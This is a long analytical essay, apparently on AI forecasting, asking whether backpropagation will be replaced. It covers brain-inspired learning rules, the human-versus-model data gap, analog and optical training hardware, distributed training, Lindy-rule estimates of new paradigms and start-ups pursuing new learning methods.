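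Other parts of the brain may learn differently. Kornfeld, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An anatomical substrate of credit assignment in reinforcement learning*, mapped the wiring of a brain region that songbirds use to learn their songs. The wiring fits a form of *node perturbation*, in which neurons vary their activity at random and the brain reinforces variations that lead to a better result. This resembles the gradient estimators that work poorly for training large language models. A bird can evidently learn a song this way, but the method doesn't seem better than backpropagation.

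### A rule that might beat backpropagation

Some neuroscientists think the brain's learning rule is better than backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) propose a principle called *prospective configuration* in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*. Under this principle, neurons first settle into the activity they should have had, and the weights then change to make that activity more likely next time. Backpropagation changes the weights first, which then changes the activity. Predictive coding networks follow prospective configuration when they settle fully.

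In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should lower its expectation of the sound but not of the smell. To see the difference in a minimal network, suppose the sight of the river activates one hidden unit, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all three weights are 1. Both predictions are then 1, but the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

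Backpropagation lowers the weight from the hidden unit to the sound and the weight from the river to the hidden unit. The smell prediction also depends on the second weight, so for a small step it falls by half as much as the sound prediction, even though the smell prediction was correct.

In prospective configuration, the hidden unit first settles at ⅔, which balances its three mismatches. At that level it predicts too little smell, so the rule also strengthens the weight to the smell. The smell prediction now falls only a seventh as much as the sound prediction.

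Song and colleagues found that their method also produced less interference of this kind than backpropagation in larger networks, and that the advantage grew with depth. Their method learned faster than backpropagation when the network updated after every example, forgot less when it alternated between two tasks, and did better with limited data. It also reproduced the results of some experiments on human learning that backpropagation couldn't.

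Animals face these conditions, but large AI training runs average each update over millions of tokens, which removes much of the erratic behaviour that hurts backpropagation when it learns one example at a time. The tests used small networks and datasets, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that settling takes a lot of computation. Innocenti and colleagues found that predictive coding approaches ordinary gradient descent in very wide networks, which suggests that the advantage could shrink with scale. Prospective configuration looks most promising for continual learning, where interference is a serious problem and models can't rely on large, mixed batches.

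### Does backpropagation learn better than the brain?

Hinton has come to suspect that backpropagation is a better learning algorithm than the brain's. In an earlier interview, the University of Toronto's *U of T’s Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that a trillion weights might be enough to exceed a brain with a thousand trillion. At the CBMM (2023) anniversary panel, held by an MIT centre for research on intelligence, he said that digital systems using backpropagation were probably a better form of intelligence, but one that needed too much energy to evolve. He no longer believed, as he had for fifty years, that AI would work better if it were more like the brain.

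Hinton's main evidence is how much knowledge these systems store in relatively few weights. But in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), he also credits the ability of identical copies to learn from different data and then share what they learned. That is an advantage of digital hardware, and another learning rule running on the same chips could use it too.

Hinton and Lagerros may also mean different things by "better". A brain has very roughly 100 trillion synapses and about a billion seconds to reach full productivity, or 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. A compute-optimal language model is trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Backpropagation could be better at compressing a huge amount of text into comparatively few weights, and the brain better at using its many connections to learn from a few examples.

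AI progress since 2018 has weakened Lagerros's first premise. One of his examples was that people know not to drive off a cliff without trying it. As late as 2021, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, told Quanta Magazine that brains learn and generalize better and faster than the best AI. Systems trained by backpropagation have since become very strong at mathematics, programming and much else. Their progress is more direct evidence about what engineering can achieve than any discovery about neurons.

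Even the claim that people learn faster than neural networks needs qualifying. Hinton argues that people used to compare an MIT student, who already knew a great deal, with a network that knew nothing. He says the difference is much smaller when the student and a trained language model both learn a new task. People also rely heavily on what they already know. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues found that people finished a simple video game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised familiar objects such as ladders and keys.

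The premise still holds for training from scratch and for many physical skills. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel points out that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars need at least a thousand times more data, even if the teenager's earlier life is counted as training data.

### How large is the data gap?

Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The start-up Flapping Airplanes says humans are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than AI models, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Patel's word count gives the same range for a model trained on 20 to 200 trillion tokens.

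The ratio depends heavily on what counts as data. The table compares a person with a model trained on 50 trillion tokens. Each word counts as one token and each token as 17 bits, which is enough to identify one token in a vocabulary of about 130,000.

| What counts as human data | Amount in tokens | Model's data relative to this |
|---|---|---|
| Words by adulthood | 200 million | 250,000 times as much |
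| Words and the whole genome | 550 million | 90,000 times |
| Words and sensory input, roughly converted to tokens | 100 billion | 500 times |
| Words heard by 1,000 specialists | 200 billion | 250 times |
| Raw signals from the senses | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1/450 as much |

The last row uses Zheng and Meister's estimate that the senses gather at least a billion bits a second (*The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, 2024). By that measure, people receive far more data than language models do, but most of it is redundant, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Zheng and Meister also estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. If people learned at that rate, they would take in about 220 million tokens during childhood, almost the same as the word count.

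The 100 billion in the third row is within Patel's range of tens to hundreds of billions. He doubts that this input explains human intelligence, because people who are blind or deaf develop the same general intelligence with much less of it. This is a strong objection to counting raw sensory data, though blind and deaf people still learn a lot through touch and movement.

Evolution is often treated as a kind of pretraining. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is far too little to set the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. Adding the whole genome to the word count reduces the ratio less than threefold. Those bits could still be very useful, for example if they specify the brain's initial wiring, its learning rules or the drives that direct a child's attention. Imitating the genome's limited size, known as the "genomic bottleneck", might let artificial networks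 learn from far less data, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. Copying the initial wiring or the drives wouldn't require a new learning rule.

Breadth is the hardest difference to adjust for. A language model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, and no person knows all of that. The figure of 1,000 specialists in the table is only an illustration, and it probably overcorrects because specialists share so much basic knowledge. Patel adds that models need a lot of data even to learn one more skill. Companies pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for one kind of task, and the model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem.

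Brains are also bigger, and bigger models need less data. The Chinchilla scaling law limits how much this can explain. If a compute-optimal model could have infinitely many parameters, it would reach the same loss with its data reduced by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β),

where α and β are the scaling exponents for parameters and data. With the original values of 0.34 and 0.28, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve altogether.

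Kim and colleagues' models allow a more controlled comparison because they were trained on 200 million tokens, about as many words as a person takes in while growing up. Even with the best training recipe, models trained on so little text remain far less capable than an educated adult. The gap is real, but the adjustments leave its size uncertain by a factor of a thousand or more, and nobody knows how much of it comes from the learning rule.

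### Does AI need to learn like a person?

Patel gives a reason to doubt Lagerros's third step, which assumes that human-level AI requires human-like learning. Training a person on every public code repository would be absurd, because the person could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model that way once and use it in billions of sessions, so even very inefficient learning can pay for itself. Patel thinks this works best for common tasks that developers can prepare a model for. The data gap could matter much more in the many jobs, including software engineering, that regularly involve unfamiliar problems.

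If current methods are good enough to reach human-level AI, a better algorithm can only bring the date forward. Core Automation, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek, wants models that need 100 times less data. If the number of operations per token stayed the same and effective compute grew 15× a year, that would save 1.7 years. The 100,000-fold gain at the low end of Flapping Airplanes' range would save a little over four years. If current methods aren't good enough, the date depends on when someone finds the missing idea, and the brain gives little indication of when that will be. Forecasters can therefore accept the same data gap and still disagree about timelines. In Cotra's lifetime anchor, human-like learning is a route to much earlier AI, while Lagerros treats it as a reason for delay.

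## Could new hardware favour a different algorithm?

An algorithm that needs more operations than backpropagation could still be the better choice if a new device ran those operations quickly enough or with little enough energy. So far, no such device has trained a large model as well as backpropagation does on ordinary chips, and the largest demonstrations still do part of the computation digitally.

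### Why today's chips suit backpropagation

Backpropagation consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. The forward pass uses each layer's weights W, and the backward sweep uses their transpose Wᵀ, the same weights with rows and columns swapped. Graphics processing units (GPUs) do these multiplications very fast. They store the weights as numbers in memory and can read them in either order, and chips of the same design produce nearly identical results. When a model is too large for one chip, fast links between chips carry the activity forward and the errors back.

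In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at matrix multiplication. Progress had to wait until researchers began using GPUs in the 2000s, which companies had developed for graphics and video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

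Today's hardware could likewise be holding back alternatives to backpropagation. Hooker describes a similar problem with capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very slowly on AI chips. Poorly suited hardware can explain why a method runs slowly, but not why it learns less from the same number of operations. Filipovich and colleagues counted operations rather than hours when they tested direct feedback alignment (DFA), and it still did worse than backpropagation. Hardware could have affected that result only indirectly, for example by making the transformer the standard design to test.

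### Mortal computation

Hinton goes further and questions whether software and hardware should be separate. A digital model is "immortal" because it can run on any suitable machine and outlast each one, but this requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. A "mortal" computer would use very low-power analog components and learn to exploit their quirks. Whatever it learned would work only on that device and disappear when the device failed.

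This kind of computer needs a learning algorithm that works without an accurate model of the hardware, which rules out textbook backpropagation. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence may require this approach. Hinton is more doubtful because he thinks backpropagation scales much better than any procedure found so far for analog hardware.

Mortality would also make AI more expensive to deploy. A company can copy a digital model exactly, but it can transfer what a mortal device has learned only by training a new device to imitate its outputs, which Hinton describes as slow and painful. Even if imitation took a thousandth as much effort as the original training, equipping a million devices would take as much effort as a thousand training runs.

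### What goes wrong on analog devices

In a *physical neural network*, a physical process does some of the arithmetic. One common design is the crossbar, a grid of wires with an adjustable resistor at each crossing. The inputs are voltages, the weights are the resistors' conductances, and the outputs are the summed currents along each wire. Optical devices encode the inputs in light instead. *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2024) explains that the optical energy needed per multiplication is inversely proportional to the length of the vectors, while in digital electronics the energy per multiplication stays about the same.

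Nobody knows exactly what the device computes, however. Suppose the two output weights in the worked example are physical components. Engineers set them to 3 and −1, but manufacturing variation makes them behave like 2.7 and −1.2. With hidden activities of 1 and 2, the real output is 0.3, while a simulation predicts 1. The target is 2, so engineers who train the network in simulation correct an error of −1 when the true error is −1.7. A network that works perfectly in the simulation will therefore be wrong on the device.

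*Physics-aware training* reduces this problem by running the forward pass on the device and the backward sweep in the simulation. It measures the true output error of −1.7 and multiplies it by the assumed weights, which gives hidden errors of −5.1 and 1.7 instead of the correct −4.59 and 2.04. The angle between the computed and correct error vectors is only about 5.5 degrees, so the update still helps. Researchers have trained optical, mechanical and electronic systems this way, but the backward sweep needs an ordinary computer and a reasonably good simulation.

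Some optical circuits can do the backward multiplication. Light can pass through them in either direction, so sending the error in from the output end multiplies it by the transpose of the weight matrix. This works best when the circuit loses almost no light. The non-linear functions usually still run on digital electronics, and backpropagation also has to store the activities from the forward pass, normally in digital form. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025), converting signals from analog to digital takes up most of the chip area and power in such designs. Temperature changes and mechanical drift can also alter the device between steps.

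### What have researchers trained?

Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) concluded in a *Nature* review that no method had yet matched backpropagation on large models. Their preprint lists three requirements for an ideal method, and no known method meets all three. An ideal method should need no mathematical description of the device, train faster and with less energy than an ordinary network of the same accuracy, and tolerate noise, drift and differences between devices.

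Random perturbation meets the first requirement, because it only needs measurements of the output. But its gradient estimates are noisy even on GPUs, and the device adds noise of its own. *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training* (2026) reports a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.022 for gradient estimates on an optical network. If this is a ratio of amplitudes, reducing the noise to the level of the signal would take about 2,000 measurements per step. The paper concludes that training from scratch would be little better than a random walk, so the team first trained a digital version by backpropagation for 4.7 hours. However, they measured the noise near the trained solution, where gradients are usually small, so training from scratch might be more feasible than the paper concludes.

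*Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) combines perturbation with a separate goal for each layer, but its photonic test used an emulated network with only two layers. Language models may also be able to do some of the tuning. *In Situ Training of Optical Neural Networks by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a commercially available model that chose its own experiments on a real optical device and used the results to adjust the device. The model did about as well as backpropagation through a calibrated simulation, with almost no expert help, though the device was equivalent to a single layer of a larger network.

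Astralora, a method from the Russian institute AIRI and its partners, is one of the few to have trained a language model of a reasonable size. Chertkov, Basharin and colleagues (2025), in *Low-rank surrogate modeling and stochastic zero-order optimization for training of neural networks*, replaced some of the layers in a GPT-2-type model with simulated photonic ones. Each training step has four parts:

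1. The text passes through the digital and photonic layers as usual.
2. Ordinary backpropagation carries the error down to the output of a photonic layer.
3. The method perturbs the photonic layer's settings 100 times to estimate how to change them.
4. A *surrogate*, a compressed digital approximation of the photonic layer, passes the error on to the layers below. The method then updates the surrogate with new measurements from the device.

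The all-digital model had 417 million parameters and a perplexity of 23.80. The ranges below cover four types of simulated device, and lower numbers are better.

| Number replaced | One linear layer per block | The whole feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0–24.3 | 24.3–25.0 |
| 4 | 25.0–25.3 | 25.0–25.5 |
| 8 | 26.8–27.1 | 27.1–28.5 |
| 12 | 30.3–30.9 | 30.9–32.1 |

Replacing all twelve is roughly equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of three, based on the scaling exponent that Filipovich and colleagues found for backpropagation.

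It is unclear how much the photonic layers learned. Each replaced linear layer had about 9.4 million adjustable settings. If the same 100 perturbations were used for the whole batch, the standard noise formula implies that the error in the gradient estimate was about 300 times as large as the true gradient. The digital layers may have done most of the learning and compensated for the photonic ones. Training the same model with the photonic layers frozen at random settings would test this, but Chertkov and colleagues compared the language models only with the all-digital version.

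The surrogate also seems to save little at this size. Updating it takes over 2,000 measurements, while sending in each of the layer's 1,536 inputs separately would reveal the whole matrix. The devices were also simulated, so the experiment avoided the drift and variability that make real devices hard to train.

*Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures* (Wang, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest optical experiment. It used real hardware, but only to multiply the output error by DFA's random matrices using light. Carron (2026), one of the researchers, says they trained transformers and other networks with more than a billion parameters and got good results on language and images. Using optics only for this step saves at most a third of the operations. Filipovich and colleagues had already credited DFA with this saving in their scaling study,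 and it still did worse than backpropagation.

*Neuromorphic* chips imitate neurons that communicate in brief spikes. Their return connections could use the spike-based alignment rule from Gierlich and colleagues, which uses the timing of spikes to learn return weights that match the forward weights. The rule matches the effect that two neurons have on each other, so it also corrects for differences between components that should be identical. In the largest test, it aligned the last three layers of a simulated five-layer image network. Accuracy on three sets of small images was better than with fixed random feedback but worse than with backpropagation. The project's leader, Mihai Petrovici, says in Watson's *Berner Forschende entwickeln neuen Lernmechanismus für KI* that the aim is to enable new energy-efficient computers, not to replace existing methods on conventional ones.

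Thermodynamic and probabilistic computers use random fluctuations to compute. *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026) describes a machine made of units that flip randomly between 0 and 1 with adjustable probabilities. One version reached its target 73 times faster than a GPU with under 2% of the energy. For a version with a million units, the GPU used 3.6 to 5.1 times as much energy. The tests were searches for low-energy arrangements of linked units, which is a different problem from training a neural network.

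In *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware*, Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues (2026) simulated a chip that computes inside its own memory. They estimated that it would run their probabilistic learning model over 1,000 times faster than data-centre hardware. But GPUs run this model badly because they constantly have to fetch data from external memory. The speed-up therefore doesn't show how the chip compares with a GPU training an ordinary network to do the same task, which is the comparison a forecaster needs.

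### What a comparison of operations misses

Counting operations leaves out how much energy each one takes and how many devices manufacturers can produce. Suppose a developer has power P and n devices that each perform s operations a second, and each operation uses energy e. The rate of training is then

min(P / e, n × s) / m,

where m is how many operations the method needs for each one that backpropagation needs.

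Suppose a data centre has one million ordinary chips that draw one kilowatt each, or one gigawatt in total. A new device is equally fast but 100 times more energy-efficient, so it draws 10 watts. But its learning method needs 20 times as many operations.

If power is the only limit, the data centre can run 100 million of the new devices. Together they perform 100 times as many operations, but training needs 20 times as many, so it runs five times as fast. If factories can make only one million of the devices, training runs at a twentieth of its original speed. The data centre then uses only 10 megawatts and can't use the spare power without more devices.

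| Devices available | Power used | Training speed | Change in dates if effective compute grows 15× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 gigawatt | 5× | 7 months earlier |
| 20 million | 200 megawatts | 1× | None |
| 1 million | 10 megawatts | 0.05× | 13 months later if developers switched |

If the comparison used equal numbers of operations, every case would show the twentyfold loss in the last row. In practice, developers with only a million of the new devices would keep their existing chips and perhaps add the new ones. Adding them would make training 5% faster.

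Chip production may well be the most important limit, since Epoch AI expects it to constrain the leading laboratories more directly within a few years. Optical devices could be especially hard to produce in sufficient quantity because they are large. Momeni and colleagues calculate that a model with 10¹⁵ parameters would need about 16 square metres of light modulators.

A fivefold speed-up, like any one-off gain, saves more time when other progress is slow. If a power shortage had already slowed the growth of effective compute to 4× a year, the speed-up would save 14 months instead of 7.

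But the fivefold gain assumes that the hundredfold saving applies to the whole system. Suppose it applies only to arithmetic, and that memory, signal conversion and communication use 4% of the energy in an ordinary system. If these use as much energy per operation on the new device, the whole gain disappears. The optical estimate that Momeni and colleagues cite does include the energy used to load data from memory. By that estimate, plausible hardware would be roughly 100 times as efficient as 2023 electronics, but for running language models, not training them. Momeni and colleagues think commercial success would require an advantage of thousands or even millions of times.

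The number of extra operations may not stay at 20 either. If the exponents that Filipovich and colleagues measured for DFA hold, it would reach 100 once the compute used for backpropagation had grown eightfold, which takes about 15 months at 5× a year. The optical advantage could grow too, perhaps to 10,000 or 100,000 for models that need 10,000 times as much computation per answer. But at a constant ratio of data to parameters, training those models would take about 10⁸ times as much compute, and DFA's disadvantage would grow about a millionfold. The exponents can't be trusted that far, but efficient hardware clearly still needs a learning rule that scales.

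Developers could also benefit from the new devices without changing the algorithm, by using them to generate attempts in reinforcement learning. If that stage used half the energy and moved to a device 100 times more efficient, total energy use would fall by almost half while backpropagation continued on GPUs. The device would have to accept new weights fast enough to keep up with training, which some physical systems can't do.

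### Training across distant sites

If one site can't get enough power, a developer might spread training over several. This is difficult with ordinary backpropagation because the sites have to combine their gradients at every step. The gradient for a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per number.

Evolution strategies avoid this because the sites exchange only scores. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, keeps backpropagation but reduces how often the sites communicate. Each site trains on its own for about 500 steps, and then the sites average their weight changes. The figures in the table are based on an assumed link speed of 100 gigabits a second.

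| What the sites exchange | Average data per step | Average time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients at every step | 2 terabytes | 160 seconds |
| Weight changes every 500 steps (DiLoCo) | 4 gigabytes | 0.3 seconds |
| Scores from a million copies | 4 megabytes | 0.0003 seconds |

If each step takes 10 seconds to compute, DiLoCo reduces the communication overhead to about 3%. Exchanging scores instead could save only that remaining 3%, while EGGROLL needed about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation to train a small model from scratch. DiLoCo may learn less efficiently because the sites drift apart between exchanges, but the loss would have to be very large to make evolution strategies worthwhile for pretraining. Evolution strategies look more competitive for training on rewards, which can take far fewer copies.

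Averaging weight changes and sharing scores both fit mortal hardware poorly, because they work only if the same weights do the same thing at every site, and analog devices differ from one another.

### How long would new chips take?

According to Hooker (2020), developing a next-generation chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million. Hardware based on new materials takes 10 to 20 years to develop. A chip makes economic sense only if demand for it lasts more than three years, so manufacturers prefer to design for algorithms that developers already use.

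Ordinary chips keep improving while a new device is being developed. If their energy efficiency rose 1.49× a year, the same rate as their performance per dollar, a device 100 times more efficient than today's chips would be only 30 to 45 times more efficient than the chips on sale when it arrived two or three years later. If it took ten years to develop, it would be less than twice as efficient as the ordinary chips then on sale. With a method that needs 20 times as many operations, the device would lose its advantage about four years from now unless it improved as well.

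## How likely is a change of method, and how soon would it matter?

A new paradigm as important as the transformer has perhaps an even chance of appearing within ten years, but developers would probably still train it with backpropagation. Most researchers who expect language models to fall short want to change what a system learns or how its parts fit together. Of five prominent start-ups looking for a better approach, only two have talked about doing without gradients.

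### The Lindy calculation

Lindy's law is a rule of thumb that a method or idea that has lasted a long time will probably last about as long again. Scott Alexander uses it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) to answer people who say that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. He grants that it needs one and asks how long the new paradigm would take to arrive.

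Suppose a method is a years old, and f is the fraction of its total life that has already passed. If the present is a random moment in that life, f is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The total life is a/f, so the method survives another t years if f is less than a/(a + t). This gives

P(no successor after t years) = a / (a + t).

The probability falls to three quarters when t = a/3 and to one half when t = a. The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of a successor is 25% within three years and 50% within nine. Alexander dates modern deep learning to 2010, which makes it sixteen years old, so its chance of a successor is 25% within about five years and 50% within sixteen.

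He concludes that even someone who thinks AGI needs another idea of this size should give a 25% chance of finding it in three to five years. People who expect language models to suffice think AGI will take about that long. The comparison is a little unfair, because it compares the early end of one forecast with the middle of another. The same rule also gives a 25% chance that the transformer will go another 27 years without a successor.

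Alexander's list of landmarks leaves out backpropagation. The table adds it, dated from the 1986 work that made it famous.

| Method | Start | 25% chance of a successor within | Median wait | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning | 2024 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback | 2022 | 16 months | 4 years | 71% |
| Transformer | 2017 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
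| Deep learning | 2010 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Backpropagation | 1986 | 13 years | 40 years | 20% |
| Multi-layer networks | 1967 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, so his argument is not about the training algorithm. Under the rule, backpropagation itself has only a 7% chance of being replaced within three years.

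### How far can the rule be trusted?

The answer depends heavily on the starting date, and the rule gives no way to choose one. If we count from Linnainmaa's 1970 description, backpropagation is 56 years old and the ten-year chance falls to 15%. The chance rises to 38% if we count from 2010, when backpropagation was becoming the standard way to build AI.

The sample is also tiny. Alexander lists four landmarks at least as big as the transformer: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks, deep learning and the transformer itself. Three of these arrived in the roughly 70 years since the first. If such ideas arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of another within three years is 12%. Using only the sixteen years since 2010, which produced one, the chance is 17%. Adding the changes of 2022 and 2024 to that count raises it to 43%. Alexander's 25% is a reasonable guess within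 this range, but there are too few data to narrow the range much.

He argues that the time between advances stays roughly constant because fields usually gain researchers as they age, which offsets the delay caused by finding the easy ideas first. Because AI has gained researchers unusually fast, he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound on the wait for the next paradigm. But most of the new researchers are improving current methods, which also raises the standard that a successor has to beat.

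A bigger problem is that AGI might need more than one new idea. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in an AI news publication. Suppose two ideas are missing, each as hard to find as the transformer's successor, and researchers look for them independently. The chance of having both after t years is

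[t / (9 + t)]².

This reaches 25% after nine years instead of three, and 50% after about 22 years instead of nine. Combining Hassabis's 50% with the rule gives a 63% chance that no big idea will be missing three years from now if the gap is one idea, and a 53% chance if it is two. Most of that probability comes from the possibility that nothing is missing now.

### Would a new method start where the old one stopped?

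Alexander's second argument makes the date of the discovery less important. He expects laboratories to avoid new paradigms as long as scaling works. If it stops working, he expects them to spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, after which progress would continue from the same point at the same rate. The transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but he says most of that time went into scaling up, and the computing power now exists.

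His own rule casts doubt on a recovery within a few months. If language models stall in 2030, the rule gives a 4/13 chance, or 31%, that someone will already have found a successor as big as the transformer. In the other 69% of cases, laboratories will look through the existing proposals and find nothing of that size. The transformer will then be thirteen years old, so the median further wait under the rule is thirteen years. A stall would send many more people looking, and an existing idea might turn out to be better than anyone realized once it gets enough compute, but a quick recovery still looks less likely than a long wait.

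The argument about computing power is more convincing. Suppose a new method works at 10²¹ FLOP and the largest training runs use 10²⁷. A cautious laboratory might scale up in six tenfold steps of three months each, or eighteen months in total. If it had to wait for compute to grow at 5× a year, the same increase would take more than eight years.

A new method needs more than compute, though. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. To improve as much as language models did after GPT-2, they will need far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Such video is so scarce that start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with head-mounted cameras. Idle chips in a data centre wouldn't fix that shortage, and they wouldn't help much with a learning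 rule that needed analog devices.

History also only partly supports the idea that laboratories switch methods when the old one stalls. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the LSTM was still improving with compute when the transformer replaced it. The 2024 shift to reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning built on models that developers had already trained, so it added to the old method and risked little. In both cases developers kept backpropagation and most of the software and chips built for it. Replacing backpropagation would be a harder switch than any on Alexander's list since 2010.

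### What the sceptics expect to change

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has said that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of what will happen instead of every word or pixel, so it can ignore details that don't matter, such as the exact movement of leaves in a video. A second system would use these predictions to choose actions and learn from the results. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's version, V-JEPA 2, moved specific objects it had not seen before on command.

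LeCun's case depends on whether a model that only predicts text can learn how the world works, and the evidence is mixed. In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-type model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without telling it the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later study, transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but the street map they had implicitly learned was full of impossible routes. Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a sound model of the world, though larger models trained on more varied data may not have the same problem.

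Even if LeCun is right, backpropagation could survive. JEPA changes what a network predicts, and researchers train it with gradients.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create the image classifier that started the deep-learning boom in 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the field has now returned to research, "just with big computers". He has some grounds for this, since with the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, another hundredfold increase in compute would lower a language model's loss by only about a fifth. But small reductions in loss have often brought large gains in ability. Developers also used backpropagation in both of Sutskever's ages, so his forecast gives no particular reason to expect them to stop using it.

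Others want to add symbolic reasoning to neural networks. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that always has some small holes, however densely developers weave it. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic reasoning, which would not change how the language models are trained. In an early demonstration, its system designed a strong, light and flexible sheet with a structure like a butterfly's wing. A reporter for Transformer gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design that looked passable to non-experts. The demonstration is therefore weak evidence that language models can't solve such problems alone.

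Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, comes closer to predicting a new learning algorithm. According to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, he calls current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need a thorough reworking. That could change how networks learn, but the new method might still use gradients.

Steven Byrnes offers the most serious challenge to Alexander's picture of steady progress. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he expects a future brain-like paradigm that needs little compute and arrives abruptly. One estimate of the training compute, Cotra's unadjusted lifetime anchor, is 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Many companies could afford that as soon as they knew what to build. If Byrnes is right, language-model trends are almost useless for predicting when AGI will come, because the new method could arrive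 before language models stall and quickly go far beyond them.

A brain-like paradigm might not use backpropagation, but Byrnes expects little from changing the learning rule alone, so his forecast leaves open whether backpropagation will stay in use.

As readers of Astral Codex Ten summarize part of his case, he argues that a system trained to imitate people can't become one that keeps learning by itself, and he doubts that later training can fix this. One reader replied that models already learn by trial and error during reinforcement learning, and that companies freeze the weights before release for practical reasons. A company that let its copy of a model learn on the job would have to start again at each upgrade, and new models come out every few months. This explains why nobody sells such a system, but doesn't show that one would work well.

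Another reader pointed out that continual learning wouldn't be very useful if it were slow. A person might need five to ten demonstrations of a task. A model that learned a hundred times more slowly would need 500 to 1,000, and few employers would have the patience to give that many. So continual learning may be useful only if models also become much more data-efficient, which brings back the problem of needing two ideas at once.

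People who expect current methods to suffice can accept many of these criticisms. They need only claim, as Kokotajlo does, that language models will automate most AI research before their weaknesses stop them. According to Transformer, most leading researchers agree that more data and compute will keep improving frontier models in the near future.

| Forecast | What has to change | Would backpropagation go too? |
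|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Predicting text word by word | Probably not |
| Sutskever | Relying mainly on scale | Not implied |
| Cao | Using neural networks alone | No |
| Sutton | Current deep learning methods | Possibly |
| Byrnes | The overall design of the system | Possibly |
| Current methods suffice | Nothing essential | No |

### Who is trying?

Investors have put more than $3 billion into the five start-ups below.

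| Company | Money raised | Stated aim | Position on gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.18 billion | Much less data and compute | May replace gradient descent |
| AMI Labs | About $1 billion | World models that predict the effects of actions | No stated plan to drop them |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Over $1 billion | Learning from experience, without human data | No stated plan to drop them |
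| Core Automation | $100 million, seeking up to $500 million more | New learning algorithms, continual learning | Not specified |
| Adaption Labs | $50 million | Models that adapt as people use them | Exploring "gradient-free learning" |

Flapping Airplanes is the company to watch for a break with current training methods. The Decoder reports that its plans include new loss functions and possibly replacing gradient descent. That would go further than switching to a gradient estimator. The company raised $1 billion in October 2026 at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). This was four times its January valuation, although it has no product.

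Some of the company's work is much more conventional. It is writing its own version of the software that runs Nvidia's chips, and its co-founder Asher Spector says that getting 10% more out of each chip would be extremely valuable. That is surely true financially, but if effective compute grows 15× a year, a 10% gain would bring forecast dates forward by only about two weeks. The company could therefore justify its valuation without affecting timelines much.

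Jerry Tworek founded Core Automation after leaving OpenAI in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures that scale better than transformers. It also wants to automate its own research. Sacra's *Core Automation*, an investor profile, puts the company's first funding round at $100 million and says that by May the company was discussing another at a valuation of about $4 billion. Axios (2026) found an August filing for up to $500 million. A new learning algorithm in Tworek's sense could easily be a new objective that still relies on backpropagation.

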